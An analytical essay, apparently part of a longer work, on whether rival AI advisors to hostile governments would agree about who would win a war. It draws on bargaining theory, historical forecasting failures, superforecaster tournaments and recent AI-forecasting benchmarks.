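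Even an unbiased advisor would have difficulty estimating a government's resolve. The government may not know its own resolve, its resolve may change once a war begins, and it may hide what it does know.

Leaders can misjudge what their own citizens will support. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A government that made this mistake might underestimate public support for a long war.

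Bargaining is less likely to fail when neither side knows a fact than when only one side does. Suppose that B, like A, knew only that its losses from war would be between 0 and 0.4. B would have to act on the average, 0.2, and would accept any share of at least 0.3. A would know this, so it could demand 0.7 without risking war. B might later discover that it had settled for too little.

The value that leaders place on compromise can also change during a crisis. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) used a survey experiment on presidential approval and found that aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader increased the approval a president could expect from war and reduced the value of a compromise. In some conflicts, voters also cared about fairness, so a president seeking their approval would gamble on war rather than accept less than an equal share. If a country has a 30 per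 cent chance of winning, the bargaining model suggests offering it about 30 per cent of the prize, but its leader might prefer to fight if voters would find that settlement humiliating.

Past conduct can be a poor guide to a country's resolve, because resolve depends on what is at stake. In a talk at UCSB, Kertzer gave the example of Somalia, where the United States halted its military operations immediately after 18 of its soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu. The United States had lost more than 46,000 soldiers in battle in Vietnam. An advisor that predicted American conduct in one of these wars from the other would have been badly wrong.

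Governments also have reasons to misstate their resolve, as Germany and Russia did in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. According to Fearon, the warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

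Mobilizing an army shows resolve more convincingly than a warning does, and even an offer to talk can be evidence of it. Mastro and Siegel (2023) argue that states at war sometimes open negotiations when only a highly resilient state would choose to send that signal. An advisor that observed such signals would know more about a state's resolve, but sending them can be expensive, and mobilization can itself bring war closer.

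### The breaking point in Vietnam

In 1965 American leaders had to forecast how much North Vietnam would endure. *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) examines how they made that forecast. The leaders expected that after enough losses the Communists would give up the war in the South, at least for a time. In mid-1965, Assistant Secretary of Defense John McNaughton put the chance of success by 1968 at fifty-fifty. At the end of the year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the same odds for early 1967.

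The forecasts had some basis in history. Communist guerrillas had given up in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, and the Vietnamese Communists had accepted partition in 1954. The United States was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi, so North Vietnam could stop fighting without losing its independence. To the Americans, the North's stakes therefore looked limited.

North Vietnam kept fighting. Official American figures put Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 at about 950,000, compared with about 267,000 for the United States and South Vietnam. Mueller thinks the Communist figure is probably much too high, but still concludes that Communist losses relative to population were almost unprecedented in the international wars of the previous 150 years. Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, admitted in 1971 that he had underestimated North Vietnam's determination.

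Mueller considers the mistake reasonable. An advisor that relied on past wars would probably have made it too, because few countries had accepted such losses for a goal not essential to their survival. A well-calibrated advisor would have given some probability to such an extreme case, but it might not have identified North Vietnam as one.

Someone who studied Hanoi's leaders more closely might have done better. Jenkins (1972), in *Why the North Vietnamese Will Keep Fighting*, predicted that they would probably not abandon the war. He pointed to their Confucian upbringing, Communist ideology and national history, and to the reluctance of old men to give up the mission of their adult lives, and suggested they might not find their losses unacceptable. An AI advisor could study facts like these. But Jenkins wrote after seven years of heavy fighting had already shown how much North Vietnam would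 bear, so his success is weaker evidence of what anyone could have predicted in 1965.

Even evidence directly from Hanoi was ambiguous. In 1969 an interviewer told General Vo Nguyen Giap that the Americans claimed he had lost half a million men, and he agreed with the figure. Mueller suggests that Giap may have wanted to show that such losses would not stop him. American military leaders used the same remark to argue that the enemy was hurting.

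American leaders did not foresee the change in their own country's resolve either. In 1965 there was broad agreement in Washington that preventing a Communist victory in South Vietnam was vital. According to Mueller, that consensus had changed by 1968.

### When resolve decides who wins

The 1965 forecasts were about who would win, but they depended on when North Vietnam would stop fighting. Fearon also lists a population's willingness to fight a long war among the private facts that affect a state's chance of victory. In such a war, p already includes an estimate of resolve, so it can't be cleanly separated from the costs of war.

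Suppose a war will continue until one side gives up. Both advisors agree that each year of fighting would kill 30,000 of A's soldiers and 60,000 of B's. A's advisor thinks B would give up after somewhere between 200,000 and 500,000 deaths, with every number in that range equally likely. A's chance of winning then depends on how long A would keep fighting.

| Deaths A will accept | When A would give up | B's deaths by then | A's advisor's estimate of A's chance |
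|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | After 4 years | 240,000 | 0.13 |
| 150,000 | After 5 years | 300,000 | 0.33 |
| 210,000 | After 7 years | 420,000 | 0.73 |

The two armies are the same in every row. If both sides know that A will accept at most 150,000 deaths, A's advisor puts A's chance of winning at one third. But if B's government has secretly decided to accept up to 400,000, B's advisor knows that A would give up first and puts A's chance at zero. The advisors disagree about who would win even though they agree completely about material power.

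B's resolve now affects A's return from war as well as B's own, so the two sides have interdependent values. This makes an honest exchange of estimates more useful. If B's advisor reports that A has no chance, A's advisor can infer that B would accept at least 300,000 deaths. But B wants A to believe this whatever B's real limit is. Fey and Ramsay's arbitrator also can no longer award A a share equal to p, because the two sides do not agree on p.

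A disagreement of this size does not always rule out a deal. If both governments foresaw years of heavy losses, there would be a wide range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting. The danger is greater when one of them expects its opponent to give up quickly, because it then also expects to lose little in a war.

The advisors could still agree on conditional forecasts (what would happen if some condition held). They might use the same evidence about weapons, supplies and rates of loss to agree on A's chance of winning for every combination of limits. The governments would then know that they disagreed only about who would give up first. Forecasters of the war in Ukraine faced the same question in 2022.

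How much agreement on material power would help advisors agree on a winner depends on the kind of war. If A could seize an island in two days, before either side's losses came near the most it would accept, those limits would barely affect A's chance of success. Advisors who agreed on material power would then nearly agree on who would take the island. They could still disagree about who would win if B refused to accept the loss and fought on for years.

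## Why skilled human forecasters stay apart

The American leaders who misjudged North Vietnam were not practised forecasters, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Skilled forecasters who see similar evidence and have time to argue should agree more closely. If they still disagree, the reason matters because a superintelligent advisor would lack some human faults but might share others.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert predictions in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected experts' predictions, waited, and found that the specialists did barely better than chance (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Later work identified a small group with much better records, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which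 has run two studies of what happens when superforecasters and specialists try to change each other's minds.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The long-range answers couldn't be scored until 2100, so the organizers also paid bonuses to persuasive participants who predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

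The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The rows about AI show only the AI specialists' forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

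Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions whose answers carried little risk of embarrassing them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

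A more mundane explanation is that the participants did not argue enough. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

Very small probabilities are also hard to report consistently. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. Forecasts of who would win a war are usually closer to 50%, where the format should matter less.

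### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute's second study tested whether more argument would reduce disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most of them studied its risks.

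The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs for video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six people in the worried group lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. To move from the sceptics' final median to the worried group's, a Bayesian would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't.

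The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So no single answer they found would settle the dispute, and the two groups disagreed about what most news would mean.

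Much of their disagreement was about how to reason. Both groups distrusted long chains of events, but they started from different ideas of what would happen by default. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought that a long chain of things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with the worried group giving a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30.

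The groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the worried group's median forecast would fall to 6 per cent, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics would raise theirs to 1 per cent if superforecasters as a group became much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants took someone's change of mind as a sign of new evidence only when they respected that person's reasoning.

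Scientists who collaborate with their critics seem more willing to change their minds. In a survey of such scientists reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. But many of these collaborations produce new data, whereas the people debating AI had mostly arguments to exchange.

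The AI study also shows that conditional forecasts can be unstable. The worried participants estimated how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour. A forecast of who would win a war that may never happen is also conditional, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

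### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups had also been too hopeful about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

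Across all the answered questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Rivals might likewise benefit from averaging their advisors' estimates, but each would have an incentive to distort its own first.

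The correlations between accuracy on the answered questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so these results did not show whose long-term views to trust. A participant who had been wrong about the Olympiad had no strong reason to change their view on extinction.

The 2023 study also asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20 per cent chance and the worried group 10 per cent, but both groups said it would hardly change their view of the danger. The sceptics' median estimate would be 0.12 per cent if it happened and 0.10 per cent if it didn't, and the worried group's would be 20 per cent and about 24 per cent. Rival governments could likewise both be surprised by a new weapon's success in a foreign war and still disagree about who would win a war between them.

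### Agreement in the laboratory

Experiments can test the agreement theorem more directly, because the experimenter decides what each person knows. In *Public and Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) gave people private information and had them act on it. The experimenters then published a single statistic summarising everyone's actions, and the participants revised their views and acted again. After enough rounds, perfect Bayesians would have pooled everything they knew. The theory roughly predicted what people did, but they learned less from each round than they should have and pooled only part of their information.

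Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, studied why people continue to disagree even when they know they disagree. They show in theory that opinions can diverge when people have to combine two kinds of information into a single opinion, as a general does when using reports on weapons and morale to judge who will win. In their experiment, however, participants continued to disagree even after receiving enough information to agree. Participants properly used information they saw directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from others' actions.

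This is a problem for the argument for convergence, which relies on rivals learning from each other's estimates alone, the kind of inference people do worst. Generals who discount a rival's confidence may be making the same mistake as the laboratory participants, even when they don't suspect the rival of bluffing.

Partial learning may still be enough to avoid a war. In the air-defence example, the advisors first put A's chance of winning at 0.7 and 0.4, and would have agreed on 0.55 if each had given the other's evidence its full weight. With only 40 per cent of that weight (measured in log odds), their estimates would have been about 0.65 and 0.45, a gap just small enough for a deal when the combined costs of war are 0.2.

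### Forecasts before wars

Governments seldom record their forecasts as carefully as a tournament does, but some left statements clear enough to compare with what happened.

In 1911, during a crisis with Germany over Morocco, the French prime minister, Joseph Caillaux, asked General Joseph Joffre whether France had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. Joffre said no, and Caillaux negotiated. By September 1912 the French general staff thought that France and its allies would have the better chance of victory if a war began in the Balkans. In the spring of 1914 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Germany's war plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France.

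The two sides disagreed about who would win, as Blainey's theory predicts, but most planners in both alliances made the same mistake of preparing for a short war. A few people doubted it would be short. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, told his colleagues in August 1914 to expect at least three years of fighting, and Moltke himself had privately feared a long struggle. The war lasted more than four years and killed around nine million soldiers.

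In the bargaining model, if both sides underestimate how long a war will last, they also underestimate its costs, so a disagreement about who will win is more likely to prevent a deal. The mistake does not widen the disagreement itself. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, their estimates differ by 0.3. That gap rules out a deal if each side expects the war to cost it 0.1 of the prize, but not if each expects it to cost 0.4.

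Before the 1991 Gulf War, most American forecasters made the opposite mistake. They expected the United States and its allies to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but with heavy losses. The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, estimated that about 10,000 Americans might die. Mearsheimer came closer, expecting fewer than 1,000 deaths and a ground war of less than a week. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and about 150 Americans died in battle in the whole campaign.

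Overestimating the costs should have made a settlement easier, so this error cannot explain the war. Saddam Hussein's view of American resolve may explain more. In July 1990 he told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He and the American analysts had similar numbers in mind, but they disagreed about what the United States would do if it lost that many. Its losses never reached that level, so the disagreement was not tested.

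In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. According to a later reconstruction by researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, Russia planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days. Russian forces attacked on 24 February and had retreated from around Kyiv by early April. The American and Russian governments were rivals with separate intelligence services, yet they had agreed on a forecast that was badly wrong. Ukraine's government, whose estimate mattered most for a settlement, chose to fight.

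American and French officials also read the situation differently, although the Americans had shared much of their intelligence with allies. The Americans expected an invasion. That March, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said his country's intelligence services had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, which the Americans underestimated, but wrong about whether Russia would invade. Neither side could have learned which part of the other's reasoning was sound by exchanging probabilities of an invasion.

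Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. American intelligence had made the reverse error in Afghanistan the previous year, estimating in June 2021 that the government in Kabul might last six months after American troops left. In August it cut the estimate to about 90 days, and Kabul fell within a week, before the last troops had gone. Analysts could count soldiers and equipment in both countries but could not tell which army would fight.

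These wars are not a fair sample, because people remember the forecasts that failed. They still show that two sides can disagree about who will win while sharing a false belief, and that more agreement would not always have made their forecasts better.

### What an advisor would shed and what it might keep

Differences in information explain little of the dispute about AI, because the participants had two months to share what they knew and few reasons to hide it. Such differences explain more of the disagreement about who would win a war, because the best evidence is secret before the war starts. Superintelligent advisors would learn more from the evidence they had, but they would still have this reason to disagree for as long as their governments kept secrets.

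It is harder to say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from bias and how much from different worldviews. Karger and colleagues favour biased searching as an explanation of the disagreement in the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the tournament, observe that the groups in the later study started with different priors and saw little new evidence. Better reasoners should converge if bias is the main cause, but they could understand each other perfectly and still disagree if the cause is different priors.

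The evidence suggests that forecasters disagree partly because of errors and partly because of different priors. People who overestimate how many others share their fears are making an error that an AI advisor could avoid. But both groups in the later study understood the opposing case, and their disagreement about what happens by default looks like a difference in priors. Military history doesn't settle whether a war between two great powers would be more like past wars between them or more like the first use of a new weapon, just as the history of technology didn't settle whether AI would resemble earlier inventions.

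People tend to choose one of the two comparisons, but a superintelligent advisor could test each on thousands of past cases and give both some weight. Two advisors that did this would probably end up closer together than the sceptics and the worried group did. But where the past cases were few or unlike the present one, the weights would still depend partly on the advisors' priors, which can differ even between equally able reasoners.

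Motivated reasoning is the easiest fault to remove in principle, because an AI advisor has no career or reputation to protect unless its makers give it something similar. Practice at being scored also seems to help people. Harford reports that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A government could bring motivated reasoning back by rewarding its advisor for welcome answers, or by consulting several advisors and listening to the most optimistic.

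People in the laboratory discounted each other's actions even though the information behind those actions was good. An ideal advisor would also avoid this error and give a rival's estimate the weight it deserved. But in a crisis, B's advisor would have good reason to discount what A's advisor told it, because A might be lying to get better terms. B's advisor might therefore hardly change its own estimate.

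## How closely AI forecasters agree, and why

AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best people do, and different systems often give similar answers. This gives some support to the idea that rival advisors would agree. But the systems may agree partly because they rely on the same books, news reports and betting odds, and the advisors of hostile governments would share fewer sources.

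### Where AI forecasting stands

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions ask how a published series, such as a share price, will change. Its market questions come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

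The institute considers these results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. The human forecasts also date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although people forecast better in teams. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.)

More recent comparisons come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose seasonal Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI won the Cup for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now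 beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best automated forecasters (bots). To calculate the score, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts each one back into a typical ratio.

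| Period | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

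The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that trained people are already close to that limit. AI now forecasts about as well as trained people, but not clearly better, so the prediction is still open. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle it.

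If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a superintelligent advisor would be no better than a good human team at estimating the odds of a war, but two such advisors might still agree closely. Suppose two forecasters have the same evidence, and each has an average squared error only 0.0025 above the lowest that the evidence allows. Each is then typically within 0.05 of the best possible estimate, so they are typically within 0.1 of each other. Forecasters who are equally accurate but not close to the best possible estimate may be much further apart. For example, on events that have an even chance of happening, someone who always says 0.6 and someone who always says 0.4 will get the same score in the long run.

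### How close the forecasts are

Alexander tried two commercial AI forecasters on the same questions. One gave a 7 per cent chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and the other gave 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. The two systems gave chances of 1 and 2.2 per cent for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres.

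These are only two questions, and both concern unlikely events, for which percentages cannot differ by much. The second system's estimate for the treaty was more than twice the first's, but the gap was only 1.2 percentage points. Estimates of who would win a war between comparable powers could differ by much more.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a larger test on events with less predictable outcomes, had seven language models forecast 104 football matches. When the models forecast the same match under the same conditions, their probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the seven forecasts hardly improved accuracy because they were so similar.

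*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one oracle with some noise added.

However, errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are far apart. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An outcome that nobody could have foreseen therefore produces a similar error in every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if 50 per cent was the best possible answer each time.

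Spiro's figures also make it possible to work out how far apart the forecasts were. If e₁ and e₂ are two models' errors on the same question, the outcome cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so e₁ − e₂ is the gap between their forecasts. The average squared gap is therefore

average of e₁² + average of e₂² − 2 × average of e₁e₂.

The models can make errors on the same questions and still give forecasts too far apart for a settlement. The average squared errors were 0.183 for GPT-4o and 0.161 for Claude. The average product of their errors was about 0.142, calculated from the correlation of 0.82 and the models' average biases. The average squared gap between their forecasts was therefore about 0.06, which makes the typical gap about 0.25. For the other two pairs, the typical gap was about 0.29. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, a gap of 0.25 is enough to rule out every deal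 when each side relies on the forecast more favorable to it.

They were also older models that had to give a single number without looking anything up, and a few very large gaps can dominate an average of squared differences. Looking things up and reasoning better may bring newer systems closer together. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes models that received identical news and market data and still made substantially different forecasts because they weighted the information differently. Versions of GPT-5 made similar predictions, but two versions of Llama 4 were further apart than almost any other pair.

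Comparing forecasts directly is more useful for bargaining. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) does this using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are equal and does not depend on the outcome.

### American and Chinese models

If models from rival countries forecast differently, the difference might show up on questions about geopolitics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models from the American company Anthropic and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models had to answer from memory.

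Only 34 of the questions on recent events were about geopolitics. On these, the Chinese Qwen models had average squared errors of 0.143 and 0.149. The American Claude models ranged from 0.102 to 0.229, with versions of Claude Opus at both extremes. Those two versions differed more from each other in accuracy than the Qwen models did from most of the American models. With so few questions, much of this could be chance.

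Li and colleagues also found that the models' errors were more alike on recent events than on events that might have been in their training data. The average correlation between squared errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62. The increase came mainly from the Claude models, which tended to make the same cautious forecasts when they could not draw the answer from training.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares models including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and GLM from China. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Using a different model therefore adds some independence, though the questions tested common misconceptions rather than forecasts.

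Models from different countries also take different positions on political disputes. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, collected 19,712 responses about tensions between the United States and China. A model's country of origin, the language of the question and the issue affected the answers by similar amounts. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English.

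Guey and colleagues measured whether models take China's side in a dispute, not whether they predict that China would win a war. But their finding about language suggests that even a single model might advise an English-speaking government and a Mandarin-speaking one differently. A government could check by asking its advisor the same question in both languages.

### What rival advisors would still share

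Some of the agreement probably comes from training on the same text. Spiro suggests that the models learned human forecasters' mistakes from that text. On questions about technology, the models overestimated the chance that something would happen by 25 percentage points on average, and Metaculus's human forecasters had done the same before ChatGPT existed. On geopolitics, both overestimated by about 7 points. Across five subjects, the models' biases and the humans' had a correlation of 0.87, though five subjects are too few to establish much.

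Advisors to two hostile states would still share most of this text. Both would have learned from the public history of war and the standard theories of strategy, and would start with many of the same assumptions about how wars go. Each would also have its own military's archives, which the other would not have.

Developers can also make models alike by building one from another or training one on another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they had the same developer. In one set of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. Both may have been derived from the same earlier model. Governments would have good reason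 to avoid an advisor derived from a rival's model, because the rival would know its weaknesses and might have planted some. If they developed their advisors separately, they would remove this source of agreement.

The usual methods of finishing a model may have a similar effect. In preference optimization, developers train a model to give answers that human or automated judges prefer. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between the errors of a model's copies rose after this step, from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Two rival states would probably both use a method like this. But the experiment compared copies of the same model, so it does not show that models trained by different judges would converge. Judges in rival capitals might prefer different answers about who would win a war.

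AI forecasters also use the same news. In a crisis both advisors could still read that news, but each would also have secret reports and would allow for the other side's propaganda. Even systems on the same side agree less readily when they have different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevents herding and leads agents to revise their forecasts more when they confer. Rival advisors would have separate evidence, but their governments would often stop them from conferring.

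Market prices may explain much of the agreement in some tests. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with these prices and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the prices did. None clearly beat the prices after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, although Cassi and the human superforecasters came close.

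ForecastBench also runs its own simpler AI forecasters with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Of the 531 sets of forecasts with enough answered questions, 77 had a correlation with market prices above 0.95, including 9 above 0.99. Dominus points out that this resemblance does not prove copying. A good forecaster might reach similar figures independently, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

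Two advisors that relied on the same market price would agree without either having worked out much about the war. This would produce little agreement between the advisors of hostile states, because traders know neither side's secrets, and a market on who would win if A attacked B would have to refund every bet if the two sides settled. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched the market's forecasts of American interest rates while relying heavily on market prices. An advisor that had learned to forecast this way would lose its best source of evidence when asked who would win the war.

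Sound reasoning is the source of agreement most likely to persist among rival superintelligent advisors, and its effect should grow with ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says AI's main advantage is the speed and capacity to base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. People often lack the time for this and have to guess. Two systems that do the same analysis of the same records should get similar results.

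However, the evidence that better models agree more is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models were more likely to share their wrong answers. Sound reasoning alone would not cause that, so more capable models may also have more training text or methods in common. Rival states' advisors would keep the agreement that comes from good analysis only if they had similar evidence and priors. In the air-defence example, both advisors reasoned perfectly, but their estimates still differed by 0.3.

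### Forecasting a war that may not happen

"Who would win if we fought?" is a conditional question, while most tournament questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but expected gradual improvement.

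Conditional questions about war are also ambiguous. In the example of the secret exploit, which B's advisor gave a 40 per cent chance of existing, A's chance of winning was 0.75 with the exploit, 0.5 without it and 0.6 overall. Now suppose A would always attack if it had the exploit, but only one time in ten if it didn't. The probability that A has the exploit, given that it attacks, is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.87,

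and A's chance of winning in that case is about 0.72.

Both figures are correct. B needs 0.72 to judge a war that A chooses to start, and 0.60 to judge one that B starts or that begins by accident. Two advisors that agreed about everything could appear to disagree by 0.12 if one gave the first figure and the other gave the second. To avoid this, the governments would have to specify how the imagined war begins.

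Alexander makes the same distinction with an economic example. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so a forecast of the economy if the opposition wins does not measure the effect of electing it. One solution is to hold the other causes fixed and compare many detailed scenarios. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

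Forecasts of how a single change would affect events are hard to test in the real world because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations and fight wars. The researchers save a game, describe its state to an AI model and ask it to forecast what will happen. They can then load the saved game, change one thing and let it run again.

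*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports pilot tests with two changes to a game, one that switched a civilisation's government to a republic and one that added 500 gold to its treasury. One test, with Claude Opus 4.5, also included a placebo that changed nothing in the game. The model's accuracy stayed almost the same with the placebo but became much worse with the switch to a republic. In that test, the model had trouble working out what the change would do, not handling the wording of a conditional question, and a war would change far more than a new form of government.

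Wars and conquests in the game also break the trends that forecasters rely on. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) used the same test and states in its subtitle that more capable models "make worse forecasts when it matters most". It notes that models can do well by extending real patterns but fail when they are too confident that those patterns will last. For example, a model may see that a civilisation's treasury has grown for 60 turns and forecast more growth, shortly before a neighbour conquers that civilisation. If two advisors both relied on such a trend, they would agree until the war began.

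Researchers could also use Freeciv to test directly whether rival advisors would agree on who would win a war. They could save a game before a war, run it a thousand times from that point to find how often each side wins, and compare that frequency with the estimates of models that had seen different parts of the map. This would show how agreement depends on shared information, although a game is much simpler than a real war.

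### When both advisors are wrong

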